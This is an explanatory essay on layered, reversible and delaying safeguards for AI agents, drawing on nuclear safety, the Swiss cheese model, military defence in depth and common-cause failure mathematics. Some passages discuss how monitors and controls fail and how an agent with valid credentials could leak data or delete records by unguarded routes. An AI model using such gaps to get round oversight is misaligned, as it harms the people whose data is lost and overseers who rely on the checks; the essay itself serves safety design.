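# Layered, reversible and delaying safeguards for AI systems

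## Single-point controls, layers, reversible steps and delay

A safeguard for an AI system is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, limit or repair harm from that system. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, keeping a backup, and requiring two engineers to sign off a release. Because safeguards fail, engineers in hazardous industries have long combined several of them, preferred steps that someone can undo, and slowed dangerous processes so that people have time to notice and intervene. Developers of AI systems have adopted the same ideas and much of the vocabulary.

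### An agent with a database

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. Suppose a company gives an agent write access to its customer database so that it can correct addresses and merge duplicate entries. The company instructs the agent never to delete anything, but has no other safeguard against deletion. If the agent misreads a request to tidy up inactive accounts and issues a delete command, the database software will execute it and the records will be lost.

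The instruction was a single-point control, a safeguard whose failure alone is enough to let the harm happen. The term describes a safeguard's position rather than its quality, so an instruction that the agent almost never breaks is still a single-point control if no other safeguard would prevent the harm when it failed.

The company now adds an approval gate, which holds every delete command until an employee confirms it. A wrong deletion then requires a mistake by both the agent and the employee. Next, the company delays erasure. A confirmed command hides the records at once but erases them only a day later, and until then any administrator can bring them back. Finally, the company copies the database every night to storage for which the agent holds no credentials, and keeps the copies for some weeks. If the agent had access to the backups, it could delete them in the same mistaken clean-up.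 If a wrong deletion gets past the other safeguards, an administrator restores the records from a copy and loses only the changes made since. Engineers call this rollback, which means returning a system or its data to an earlier recorded state.

The instruction, the gate, the day's wait and the backup are now layers. A layer is one of several safeguards that must all fail before the harm happens, and defence in depth is the use of several layers so that the system stays safe if some of them fail. Whether a safeguard is a layer depends on the harm, so counting safeguards is not very informative until someone has named the harm. For example, the agent has write access and could replace every telephone number with a blank. Because overwriting is not deleting, this would break no instruction, and it would not trigger the gate or the day's wait, which apply only to delete commands. The backup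 would then be a single-point control. None of the four safeguards protects against a leak of customer data.

A reversible step is an action whose effects someone can undo within a known time and at a known cost. Delay is time that a designer deliberately adds between the start of a process and the harm it does. Postponing the deletion by a day adds a delay, and the deletion is a reversible step until that day ends. Other measures provide only reversibility or only delay. The backup makes erasure reversible without slowing it. A cap on how many records the agent can erase per minute slows the loss of the whole table but does not restore erased records.

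### Copies, compensation and postponement

Each of these ideas resembles something that gives less protection. Adding a copy of the same safeguard, for example, can look like adding a layer. The company could write its instruction into the agent's prompt twice, or have a second employee confirm each command from the same summary on the same screen. Copies help against accidents that strike one copy at random, as a second backup disk helps when the first one breaks. They help much less against a weakness they share, and a misleading summary will mislead both employees.

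A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several layers at once. Layers are independent when the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), lists fire, flooding and earthquakes as hazards that could start an accident and at the same time disable the means of coping with it. Protection against fire therefore includes physically separating redundant lines of safety systems. The French nuclear regulator, ASNR, says that using different technologies is an important element of independence. For AI, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the limiting case in which every safety technique fails under exactly the same conditions, so that stacking them adds no protection.

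Reversal is also easy to confuse with repair and compensation. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses bank fraud as an example of an error that an institution can sometimes fix afterwards, when the bank finds the fraud in time to reverse the transaction. If the money has already gone, the bank may compensate the customer from its own funds, but the transfer stands and the thief still has the money. Repair lies between reversal and compensation. Employees who have lost a customer table might rebuild it from old invoices, perhaps completely, but if nobody could have told beforehand how long this would take or whether it would work, the deletion was not a reversible step in the sense defined here. Even a perfect restoration reverses only some of the effects, because it does not recover the orders that the company missed in the meantime.

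A delay postpones an action but does not prevent it. If nobody is at work over a holiday, the approval gate holds the agent's command and the records stay where they are, but a deletion already confirmed erases them when its one-day delay ends. The delay helps only if someone notices the problem with enough of the day left to act. Its value therefore depends on the response time, the time from an alarm to an intervention that stops the process. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* describes the multiple barriers around nuclear material as contributions to detection or delay, both of which need a response. For that reason, the paper denies that such barriers are independent layers, however many a site has.

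### What a safeguard does, and when

Safeguards also differ in the stage at which they work. The IAEA report arranges nuclear safety in five levels, each of which takes over when the one before it fails:

1. Conservative design and good construction prevent abnormal operation.
2. Control and surveillance systems detect failures and correct abnormal operation.
3. Engineered safety features control the accidents that the designers planned for.
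4. Further measures limit the course of severe accidents.
5. Emergency response outside the plant reduces the effects of a release.

Without its reactor-specific details, the scheme has four functions: preventing, detecting, containing and recovering. In the database example, the instruction and the gate provide prevention and the backup allows recovery, but detection is missing. The day's wait helps only if somebody notices the hidden records, and the company has built nothing to make this likely. An alert after an unusual number of deletions would provide detection, and a cap on deletions per hour would contain the damage while someone reads the alert.

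The IAEA puts prevention first, reasoning that a plant generally performs worse once it has left its normal state, which makes measures taken at that point less effective and less predictable. It also holds that having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant without one of them. This second rule is easy to break in an office. If the nightly backup has silently stopped, the company ought to suspend the agent's right to delete, but it may be tempted to let the agent continue because the gate is still there.

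Manheim and Homewood divide the field differently, into control and oversight, terms that laws and standards often use interchangeably. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, either through technical limits or through a person whose decision is part of the process. Oversight takes place after the fact, or at the level of management and policy, and aims to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to avoid future ones. The approval gate is a form of control, while a monthly review of the deletion log and a customer's right to complain about a lost account are forms of oversight.

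Oversight cannot prevent harm without control. Testers who attack a system before its release may find a flaw, but someone must then fix the flaw or restrict the system. An anomaly detector can alert an operator, but the operator can do little without a way to stop the process. Having a person present does not guarantee control either. Manheim and Homewood warn that an employee who approves a decision already made elsewhere supplies only the appearance of human judgement. Even an attentive supervisor needs to understand what the system is doing and have time to intervene. Manheim and Homewood doubt that real-time oversight of code changes made by language models is meaningful, because programmers themselves often do not know what a change will affect.

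The border between control and oversight is not sharp. Their category of "active oversight" includes people who watch a system in real time and step in, which is hard to distinguish from control on timing alone. They accept that some cases depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. For example, a factory line with a human inspector at the end can be described as one process under control or as an automated process with oversight attached. They ask the operator to document which description applies, what risk the measure addresses and how it can fail.

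### The Swiss cheese picture

The best-known image of layered safety comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error* (2000), an article for doctors, he compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Some defences are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others are people or procedures. Every slice has holes that, unlike those in real cheese, keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

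Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and can go unnoticed for years. Reason thought it more useful to look for latent conditions. At the database company, an employee who confirms a command without reading it commits an active failure. A confirmation screen that does not show how many records the command affects is a latent condition, which the company can find and correct before anything goes wrong.

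Several people contributed to the Swiss cheese picture. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) report in *Good and bad reasons* that the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, came up with the cheese in the early 1990s. The famous version, from 2000, was a simplification for medical readers.

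The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose criticism Larouzee and Le Coze report, objects that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers and treats an accident as a chain of events, much as a 1930s model did with falling dominoes. Barriers in hospitals are not always independent, since haste can lead a technician to mislabel an X-ray and a surgeon to miss the mistake. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the holes in health care line up distressingly often, more than one would expect if they were independent. The drawing also leaves out time. It shows only whether a hazard gets through, so a slice that delays the hazard for a day looks the same as one that does nothing. Perneger (2005) remarks in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that the model directs attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. An intruder can look for holes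 instead of waiting for them to line up by chance.

Perneger also asked 85 volunteers, most of them in health care quality or management, what the parts of the model meant. All of them said they were familiar with it. Nine in ten recognised that plugging a hole makes the system safer, but fewer than a third said the same of adding a slice. Only about one in six recognised that a procedure which eases the consequences of an error is also a slice. On the majority's reading, the company's backup would not count as a defence. The sample was small and self-selected, though these volunteers would probably understand the model better than most people.

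Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model, arguing that its critics attack the simplified drawing and ignore Reason's earlier versions, one of which showed managers' decisions weakening the barriers directly. They also quote Reason's view that no experiment could refute the model and that he never meant it to be that kind of science. This defence seems fair, but it implies that a team can use the model to look for holes but not to estimate how probable an accident is.

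### How the vocabulary reached AI

The term "defense in depth" comes from the military. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), starts his account in *Defense in Depth* with the French and German armies of the First World War, which built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to stop an enemy from breaking through. During the Second World War, engineers at the Hanford plutonium reactors spoke of "lines of defense", which ran from trained operators and sealed fuel rods to a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the people running it. A 1957 US government report, which the NRC (2016) quotes, stated that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defence also failed. The term "defense in depth" apparently entered nuclear usage at Hanford in 1958, and a 1965 letter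 to Congress applied it to civilian reactors.

Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, found that even within the NRC's field people have not always used or defined the term "defense-in-depth" consistently. The NRC's glossary entry *Defense-in-depth* calls for independent and redundant layers, so that a plant does not rely exclusively on any one of them, "no matter how robust". Computer security put more emphasis on delay. Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, credits the US National Security Agency with first applying the military strategy to networks, and says its basic premise is that layers of controls slow an attacker who has already got in.

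AI developers mostly use "defence in depth" in the nuclear sense. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists it among the company's core principles and cites aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as models. It describes layers that would all need to fail before a safety incident could occur. Google DeepMind uses the same idea in a 2025 paper on its technical approach to safety, though Dung and Mai note that it does so when discussing misuse by people. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal deployment of a model built for long-running tasks after several incidents, and had rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth and monitoring whole sequences of actions.

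## What military history shows about fixed lines and defence in depth

An army that has to hold a frontier can put most of its troops on it, or it can leave a thin screen there and keep most of its strength further back. Soldiers call the second arrangement defence in depth. The argument for it has four premises:

1. An attack loses momentum as it advances.
2. The defender can give up some ground without losing what the defence is for.
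3. Crossing that ground takes time, and meanwhile the defender's reserves, the troops not yet committed to the fighting, can arrive.
4. A counter-attack by the reserves then restores the position.

Defence in depth needs both delay and reserves, because delay is wasted unless an army has reserves that can move before the attacker gets through. Nuclear engineers, who inherited the idea from the military, hope that each layer will stop an accident, whereas the forward positions of a deep military defence are usually meant only to slow the attack and wear it down until something behind them can stop it.

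### Why attacks slow down

For the first two years of the First World War, the German army in France tried to hold whatever ground it could. Commanders who lost a front trench had to retake it, and the high command dismissed some who failed. Lupfer (1981) explains in *The Dynamics of Doctrine*, a study for the US Army, that this led to heavy losses because the front trench lay well within range of the enemy's guns and the Germans kept crowding men into it. On the Somme in 1916, British artillery fired more than 1.6 million shells before and during the opening assault. The bombardment failed to clear a way for the British infantry, but it also inflicted severe losses on the Germans, who had fewer men to lose.

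In December 1916 the German high command stopped requiring its troops to hold ground at all costs. Their aim was now to exhaust the attacker while preserving their own strength. The new layout had three zones. An outpost zone, 500 to 1,000 metres deep, kept enemy patrols away and gave warning of larger attacks. Behind it was a battle zone 1,500 to 3,000 metres deep, with machine guns in scattered strongpoints, placed where possible on slopes that enemy observers could not see. The heavy guns and most of the reserves were in the rearward zone.

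Attackers who reached the battle zone had lost most of their advantages. Their heavy guns could not follow quickly over ground that the bombardment had torn up, shellfire cut their field telephone wires, and their infantry eventually advanced beyond the range of their own artillery. The defenders were falling back towards working telephones, intact railways and their own guns.

The French offensive of 16 April 1917 went much as the doctrine predicted. The infantry could not keep up with their barrage, a curtain of shells timed to move ahead of them. Once they were inside the battle zone, German machine-gunners fired on them from every side, including behind. The Germans had captured the French plan beforehand, so the battle was not a clean test of the doctrine.

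The British found a way around the doctrine that October. They attacked for shallow objectives and stopped early, so the larger German counter-attack forces, which were positioned to meet a deep advance, had nothing to strike. German commanders tried putting more men in the forward lines, suffered more casualties and went back to a thin front. An attack loses momentum only if it tries to go far, so an attacker can avoid this by taking ground in short advances. But this method is slow and causes heavy casualties, and by the winter the Allies had gained very little ground for their losses.

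Ukraine's offensive of June 2023 met a defence of the same general kind. On the main axis, from Orikhiv towards Tokmak, the Russian army had prepared three successive lines with a combined depth of about 30 kilometres. *Stormbreak*, a field study by Watling and Reynolds (2023) for the London defence institute RUSI, reports that Russian doctrine assumed minefields 120 metres deep but Russian engineers were now aiming for 500.

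The Ukrainian plan depended on speed. *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine’s Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, a RUSI study by Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024), reports that twelve brigades were to isolate Tokmak within seven days. At that pace they would have had to defeat only six Russian regiments, about 30 per cent of the forces Russia could bring to the sector. Instead, the first columns drove into narrow lanes through the mines. When a mine or missile stopped the leading vehicle, the ones behind could not turn or pass it without hitting mines, and Russian artillery then shelled the whole group.

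Further east, Ukrainian troops spent two weeks taking two villages in front of the main Russian line. According to Watling and Reynolds, the first armoured assault lost two companies' worth of equipment, a rate of loss that Ukraine could not sustain. Later attacks, led by infantry and carefully planned, kept losses low but moved the front only 700 to 1,200 metres for every three days of fighting (five days, according to their study's summary). Keeping losses tolerable therefore meant advancing slowly, which gave the Russians time to reset their defences between attacks.

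Once the attack had lost its tempo, Russia could fight with all of the 105,000 troops it had available in the sector, and the offensive achieved none of its objectives. It is hard to say how much of this the fortified lines explain. Watling and colleagues also blame late deliveries of equipment, undertrained brigades, effort spread over several axes, and poor secrecy, which allowed Russia to anticipate where the attack would come. They worked with the Ukrainian General Staff and state that their analysis is not impartial. Still, several of these weaknesses did harm by slowing the attack, and the delays mattered so much because the attackers had a deep defence to cross.

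### Whether there is ground to give

Many German officers disliked the new doctrine because it allowed retreat. Stachelbeck notes in *“Lessons learned” in WWI* that commanders contested it even though it gave troops only limited room to withdraw. Colonel Fritz von Lossberg, one of the army's best defensive tacticians, feared that so many small units moving on their own initiative would end in chaos. Yet the high command went further and voluntarily gave up whole stretches of the front. As Lupfer explains, a shorter line on better ground freed divisions for counter-attacks. But the withdrawal also let Allied propagandists claim a German defeat.

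The political harm of a retreat can outweigh the military case for it. In early 2023 Russian artillery gained control of the roads into the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. Watling and colleagues judge that withdrawing to a new line was then the best tactical course. The Ukrainian government held on because its partners were about to decide on deliveries of tanks and ammunition, and it feared the effect of bad news. About 10,000 Ukrainians were killed or severely wounded defending the city, many of them experienced soldiers whom the new brigades badly needed that summer.

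Israel had far more ground available in 1973, because the Sinai desert, which it had captured in 1967, put roughly 200 kilometres between the Suez Canal and its own border. But the government worried that Egypt might seize a strip of the east bank and then obtain a ceasefire that let it stay, so Israel chose to hold the water's edge. The Bar-Lev Line consisted of a sand rampart, in places some 20 metres high, and about thirty small strongpoints along 160 kilometres of canal. Critics, among them General Ariel Sharon, wanted a mobile defence further back. The resulting compromise left the strongpoints too weak to stop a crossing, but the plan still sent tanks forward to support them.

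When Egypt attacked on 6 October, only about half the strongpoints had garrisons, fewer than 500 men in all. One armoured division with just under 300 tanks stood behind them. Egyptian engineers cut through the rampart within hours using high-pressure water pumps. Israeli tank crews drove forward in small groups to reach the strongpoints, met infantry with guided anti-tank missiles, and lost about two-thirds of their tanks in the first day. Israel's main reserve was its civilian reservists, and the plans assumed at least 48 hours' warning to call them up. The government began full mobilisation only on the morning of the attack, so the defence needed days, but the line delayed the Egyptians by only hours.

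The Egyptian army halted a few kilometres east of the canal, under the cover of its air-defence missiles, and Israel's reserve divisions had time to reach the front. A hurried Israeli counter-attack on 8 October failed. On 14 October the Egyptians advanced beyond their missile cover and lost more than 200 tanks. The Israelis then crossed the canal and encircled an Egyptian army. Israel survived the loss of its front line because the desert behind it provided depth, though it had planned to avoid using that depth.

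In *The Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire* (1976), the strategist Edward Luttwak distinguished three systems of Roman defence. The early emperors relied on client kingdoms and mobile legions. From the late first century, Rome tried to stop enemies at a guarded perimeter. After the invasions of the third century, it turned to defence in depth, with walled towns, fortified roads and field armies that met invaders inside Roman territory. Luttwak argued that this last system could preserve the empire but turned the frontier provinces into the battlefield, and that the people who lived there got much less security for their taxes.

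Many historians doubt that Rome ever planned such a system. J. C. Mann argued in 1979 that the frontiers lay largely where conquest had happened to stop. Benjamin Isaac, in *The Limits of Empire* (1990), argued that many forts in the eastern provinces guarded roads and policed the local population, and that a row of forts on a modern map is poor evidence of a defensive system. Emperors also had a domestic reason to keep field armies close, since their rivals were usually generals. Everett Wheeler replied in 1993 that the loss of Roman planning documents does not prove that there was no planning. That is fair, but Luttwak's third system is still an interpretation of ruins and troop lists, so it cannot count as a trial of defence in depth. Luttwak's point about the provinces does not depend on Roman intentions, because the ground a defender gives up always belongs to someone.

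### What the reserve can do with the time

The Maginot Line ran along France's border with Germany, from Switzerland to Luxembourg, with much weaker works continuing along the Belgian border. It was meant to prevent a surprise attack while France mobilised, to save manpower, and to push any German offensive north into Belgium, where the best French and British divisions would meet it. The Germans largely did go round the line in 1940, as the French had expected, yet many people remember it as proof that fixed defences are useless.

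The forts themselves did well. In May the Germans took one small work, La Ferté, at the exposed western end, and its entire garrison of more than a hundred men died. In June they broke through between the forts, in the Saar and across the Rhine, after the French command had begun withdrawing the field troops who held the gaps. A few more small works fell, but none of the large artillery forts was taken by assault. Their garrisons surrendered on French orders after the armistice.

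France lost the campaign in the sector between the line and the armies in Belgium. Seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions came through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the French command had left to second-rate troops because it assumed an attacker would need a long time to get through and bring up artillery. The general responsible for the sector had run a map exercise in 1938 in which the Germans reached the river Meuse in sixty hours, but his superiors thought him too pessimistic. In 1940 the Germans reached it on the third day and crossed on the fourth, using aircraft in place of much of the artillery they had not yet brought up.

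The French had very little behind the Meuse to stop the Germans. The French Seventh Army, originally the central reserve, had gone to the far north to link up with the Dutch. Winston Churchill recalled asking the French commander-in-chief on 16 May where the strategic reserve was and being told there was none. France still had reserve divisions, including three new armoured ones, but they went into battle late and in fragments. The German tanks reached the Channel on 20 May and cut off the armies in Belgium. This attack gathered speed as it advanced, which suggests that attacks in 1917 lost momentum partly because of what the defenders did, and not simply because attacks slow down as they advance.

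Three years later, at Kursk, the Soviet army had both the depth and the reserve. *Soviet Defensive Tactics at Kursk, July 1943*, by the US Army historian Glantz (1986), is the most detailed study here. In 1941, Soviet divisions had often held very wide sectors in a single band three to five kilometres deep, and German tanks drove through the gaps between units. At Kursk, each army prepared three belts of trenches and anti-tank positions, and the next level of command added two more behind them. A rifle corps on a main line of attack defended to a depth of 15 to 20 kilometres, with about 1,500 anti-tank and 1,700 anti-personnel mines per kilometre of front. A complete reserve group of armies, the Steppe Front, waited further back with more than 1,600 tanks.

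The Germans attacked from north and south on 5 July with about 2,700 tanks and assault guns. In the north they advanced between two and twelve kilometres in seven days. One Soviet division lost 2,518 of its roughly 8,000 men in two days before handing over to the division behind it, which fought for the railway station at Ponyri with 380 guns in support. Engineers with stocks of mines moved to wherever the Germans were breaking in and laid new minefields overnight, so the position, unlike a fixed obstacle, grew thicker where the pressure was greatest.

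In the south the forward defences gave way. One German corps got through two Soviet divisions in little more than a day, while another needed two days to overcome the division east of Belgorod. By 11 July the leading tanks had passed through the prepared belts and were approaching Prokhorovka, where they met a tank army from the Steppe Front. Glantz wrote in 1986 that the battle there broke the German assault. Later historians with access to German records put German tank losses at Prokhorovka far lower than older accounts did, and Soviet losses much higher. Even on these figures, the German breakthrough met fresh Soviet forces, whereas in 1940 it had led into open country. The Soviets also had more tanks, knew the German plan, and had about three months to dig. Kursk is therefore good evidence that a well-supplied deep defence can work, but weak evidence about whether depth helps a defender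 who is short of other resources.

A smaller case from September 2022 shows the role of reserves more clearly. Russian troops near Kharkiv saw Ukraine assembling forces opposite them, but Russia had already sent its spare units south to defend Kherson, so none were left to respond. Watling and colleagues report that the Russian front there collapsed faster than the Ukrainians had expected.

### Timing the counter-attack

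A reserve can arrive too late. The Germans found in 1917 that an attacker is weakest in the short period of confusion after taking a position, before he has reorganised, dug in and brought up supplies. They therefore distinguished the immediate counter-attack, launched by whoever was nearest, from the deliberate one, which took days of planning and shelling. For immediate counter-attacks, they placed squads in the outpost zone, companies in the battle zone, and battalions and divisions further back.

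The doctrine also gave forward battalion commanders more authority. A forward battalion commander took control of any reinforcements that entered his sector, even if their commander outranked him, and nobody was to waste time asking a higher headquarters for permission. Many officers distrusted this change because it demanded more of junior leaders, who were less experienced after two years of losses.

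In December 1916, two weeks after the doctrine appeared, German generals near Verdun kept their reserves too far back, and the French consolidated their gains before the counter-attack came. Two of the generals lost their commands. The same thing happened on a larger scale at Arras on 9 April 1917, when the British attacked after firing nearly 2.7 million shells. Erich Ludendorff, who directed the German war effort, asked front-line officers what had gone wrong and concluded that the principles were sound but his commanders had not applied them. He sent Lossberg, who moved the reserves closer and arranged faster artillery support. One British corps attacked at 5.30 a.m. on 14 April, and by eight o'clock its leading units had lost two-thirds of their strength and were back where they had started.

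The German defence failed and then succeeded five days later, with the same army on the same front, so the comparison is close to an experiment. However, the British attacks of 14 April were smaller, and Lupfer observes that the German defence succeeded mostly where the terrain gave its artillery a good view.

Counter-attacks also use up the reserve. At Kursk, a Soviet tank and infantry attack on the second morning ran into the advancing Germans and gained one or two kilometres before it stopped. The Soviets held back their larger counter-offensive, which they had prepared before the battle, until the German attack in the north was nearly exhausted. In the spring of 1918, Germany used its reserves in a series of offensives. When the Allies attacked that summer and autumn, the German army still had its deep positions and its doctrine, but it no longer had enough fresh divisions to counter-attack.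 The Allies broke through the strongest of those positions in September.

### Bombers, missiles and the alert dispute

Nuclear commanders face a related problem because they need time to cancel their own attack if the warning that prompted it turns out to be false. From the late 1950s, American bombers could take off on warning and fly towards the Soviet Union under a procedure known as fail-safe or positive control. They flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue, so a crew whose radio failed would return home. The flight took hours, and the launch could be reversed for most of that time.

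A ballistic missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between continents and cannot be recalled after launch, so all checking has to happen before the launch order. A president who wants to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them in their silos has only a few minutes to check. False warnings do occur. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced signs of a Soviet attack. Bomber crews started their engines, which did not commit them to an attack, before officers established that nothing was coming.

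Keeping recallable bombers ready was also dangerous. In the 1960s the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium, and the flights ended after the second crash.

Some arms-control specialists want to add a delay to missile launches. Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel argued for this in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997). If warheads were stored away from their missiles, for example, a launch would take hours or days to prepare, leaving time to discover a false alarm. There was a precedent in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took the American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert.

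The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that the delay, which makes accidents less likely in quiet times, could add pressure in a crisis. Suppose two countries each need a day to put their missiles back on alert. One begins as a precaution, and the other sees this and begins too. Whichever country finishes first has a few hours in which it could destroy the other's missiles before they can be launched. Each government therefore has a reason to start early, and starting early looks like preparation for an attack. The US Department of Defense argued in its 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* that taking land-based missiles off alert would leave them vulnerable and force the country to rush them back into service in a crisis.

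Supporters of the measure answer that submarines at sea would survive such a strike and could retaliate, so finishing first would gain very little. Opponents doubt that both sides have equal confidence in their submarines, or that inspectors could verify the arrangement. No crisis has tested either view. The race seems seriously dangerous if a measure disables a country's whole force at once, but much less so if each side keeps some weapons the other cannot destroy. The danger also depends on whether one side can remove the delay alone and faster than the other.

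### What carries over to AI

The military argument applies to an AI system when harm has to pass through stages that take time, people can see it progressing, and the early losses are tolerable. The agent with access to a customer database meets these conditions if the company caps deletions per hour and keeps a backup. The first few hundred erased records are like the ground a defender can give up, the engineer on call is the reserve, and stopping the agent and restoring the table is the counter-attack. As at any guarded site, the delay has to last longer than the engineer takes to respond.

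The German practice of letting battalion commanders act without waiting for permission from headquarters would be easy to copy. Engineers could be allowed to switch off an agent without first finding a manager. Kharkiv shows the risk of sharing reserves. If one engineer answers the alarms of fifty agents, each agent may appear to be covered, but the engineer may already be busy when a second alarm goes off.

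The analogy is weakest on the loss of momentum. Armies slow down because soldiers tire, guns lag behind and ammunition runs out. An agent's ten-thousandth command is as quick as its first. Unless the agent runs out of budget or permissions, only the defender can slow it, through caps, waiting periods and approvals, and if those fail, it continues at full speed. Software can also be copied. A counter-attack can retake a trench, but deleting one stolen copy of a model leaves the others in place. Copying also creates a weakness for the defender. A German breakthrough near Belgorod did not open the Soviet front at Ponyri, whereas a flaw in a monitoring program is present in every copy the company has installed, and the result is a common-cause failure.

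Harm from software may also have no front line. The generals of 1940 knew that an invader had to cross the border somewhere, but an AI agent starts work inside the company's systems with valid credentials. It may do damage through a series of actions that are each permitted. It could leak data through email, a shared document or a support ticket, and a safeguard on one route does not delay data leaving by another. An intelligent adversary will search for an unguarded route, and an agent that has misunderstood its task may find one by accident.

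The alert dispute applies only partly to AI developers. A developer that has paused work on a model may hurry to resume when it sees a competitor resuming, especially if each firm can end its pause alone. But the firm that resumes first gains a commercial lead, not the ability to destroy the other's models, so the pressure to hurry should be weaker than between nuclear powers.

Some harms are unacceptable even in small amounts. If an agent publishes patients' medical records, the first record already injures someone, and no later safeguard can make readers forget it. Luttwak's question about the provinces applies even when the damage is limited, since the customers whose accounts disappear before the alarm sounds rarely decided how much loss was acceptable. Where early losses are intolerable, the forward safeguard has to stop the harm, not just slow it. Concentrating strength at the front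 then makes much more sense than the Maginot Line's reputation suggests, provided that someone has also checked for ways around the safeguard, like the forest next to the Line.

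## When an added layer lowers the risk

Suppose the database company's agent issues a wrong deletion in one clean-up job out of a hundred. The company tests the employee at the approval gate with invented commands, finds that she approves one bad command in ten, and concludes that one job in a thousand will end in a wrong deletion. But if the agent errs mostly on ambiguous requests, the employee has to judge those same requests. She may approve half of the agent's real mistakes, and the gate would then only halve the risk.

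### The product rule

For any two layers A and B, the probability that both fail on the same occasion is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. If A's failure does not change B's chance of failing, the second factor is B's ordinary failure rate. Repeating the step for each further layer gives the product rule: independent layers with failure probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ all fail with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

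Dung and Mai illustrate the rule with ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the techniques are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.1, and a single technique with a failure probability of 0.01 would then be ten times safer than all ten combined.

Real safeguards fall between these extremes, and the first formula still holds for them. An added layer multiplies the remaining risk by its probability of failing on the cases that got past the other layers, so its performance on other cases doesn't matter. If two layers have the same failure probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, the second layer fails in a fraction p + ρ(1 − p) of the cases where the first has failed. If p is 0.1, even a correlation of 0.2 raises this fraction to 0.28, which nearly triples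 the joint failures compared with independent layers. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 0.55, so the second layer stops fewer than half of the cases that get past the first.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers needed a way to put common-cause failures into their calculations, and in 1975 Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that disable all the components at once, and the rest strike each component separately. For n similar layers with failure probability p, the probability that all fail is approximately

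βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes every layer fail, and the second is the product rule applied to the remaining, independent failures. Suppose five layers each fail with probability 0.1, and a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause. The first term is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the second is 0.09⁵, or about 0.000006. All five layers therefore fail together about once in a hundred occasions, a thousand times as often as the product rule alone would give (0.1⁵ = 0.00001).

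| Number of layers | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 |

The second layer is well worth adding, and the third still helps. After that, more layers of the same kind hardly lower the risk, because nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A designer can then reduce the risk by addressing the shared cause, since halving β halves the risk, or by adding a layer that the cause does not affect. One such layer with the same failure rate of 0.1 would cut the total risk from 0.01 to 0.001, whereas a sixth layer of the old kind would barely change it.

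The model is crude because it assumes that a single cause disables either one layer or all of them. A flood may disable three pumps out of five, and engineers have developed versions of the model with separate parameters for such partial failures. Using it also requires a value for β, which operators of industrial plants can estimate from decades of records on pumps, valves and generators. AI developers have no comparable public record, so a β for AI safeguards would be a guess. They can still use the model to work out how small β would have to be for a fourth or fifth layer to be worth adding.

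### The flood at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, most of the five levels of nuclear defence at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan failed within hours, largely for the same reason.

An earthquake cut the plant's external power. The three reactors then running shut down automatically and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the site. The operator had planned for a wave of about 6 metres, and the ground beneath the first four reactors was about 10 metres above the sea. Water flooded most of the generators, the switchgear that distributed their power and, at some of the reactors, the backup batteries.

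The first level had failed because the plant was designed for a smaller wave. At the second, operators lost the instruments that showed the reactors' condition. At the third, most of the cooling systems could not run without electricity, and three reactor cores melted. The valves and pumps that staff hoped to use to limit the accident at the fourth level also needed electricity, so workers had to open vents by hand, in the dark, as radiation rose. The emergency centre outside the plant had lost communications in the earthquake, and its staff later had to leave because the building could not keep out radioactive material.

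Only one of the plant's thirteen emergency generators kept supplying power. It served Unit 6, stood on higher ground, and was cooled by air, so it did not depend on the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked. Engineers shared its output with Unit 5, and the fuel in both reactors survived. Two other air-cooled generators still worked, but the switchgear they needed was under water. Finding the weakness before the accident would have required tracing each generator's cooling and wiring and checking each part's height above the sea, because a count of the generators alone would have suggested ample redundancy.

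### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Flooding is a visible shared cause of failure, and engineers can guard against it by moving a generator uphill. Layers can also fail together without sharing any component, location or designer, because some cases are harder than others. The mathematics of this effect comes from work on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. Eckhardt and Lee examined what happens if the teams work independently in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985).

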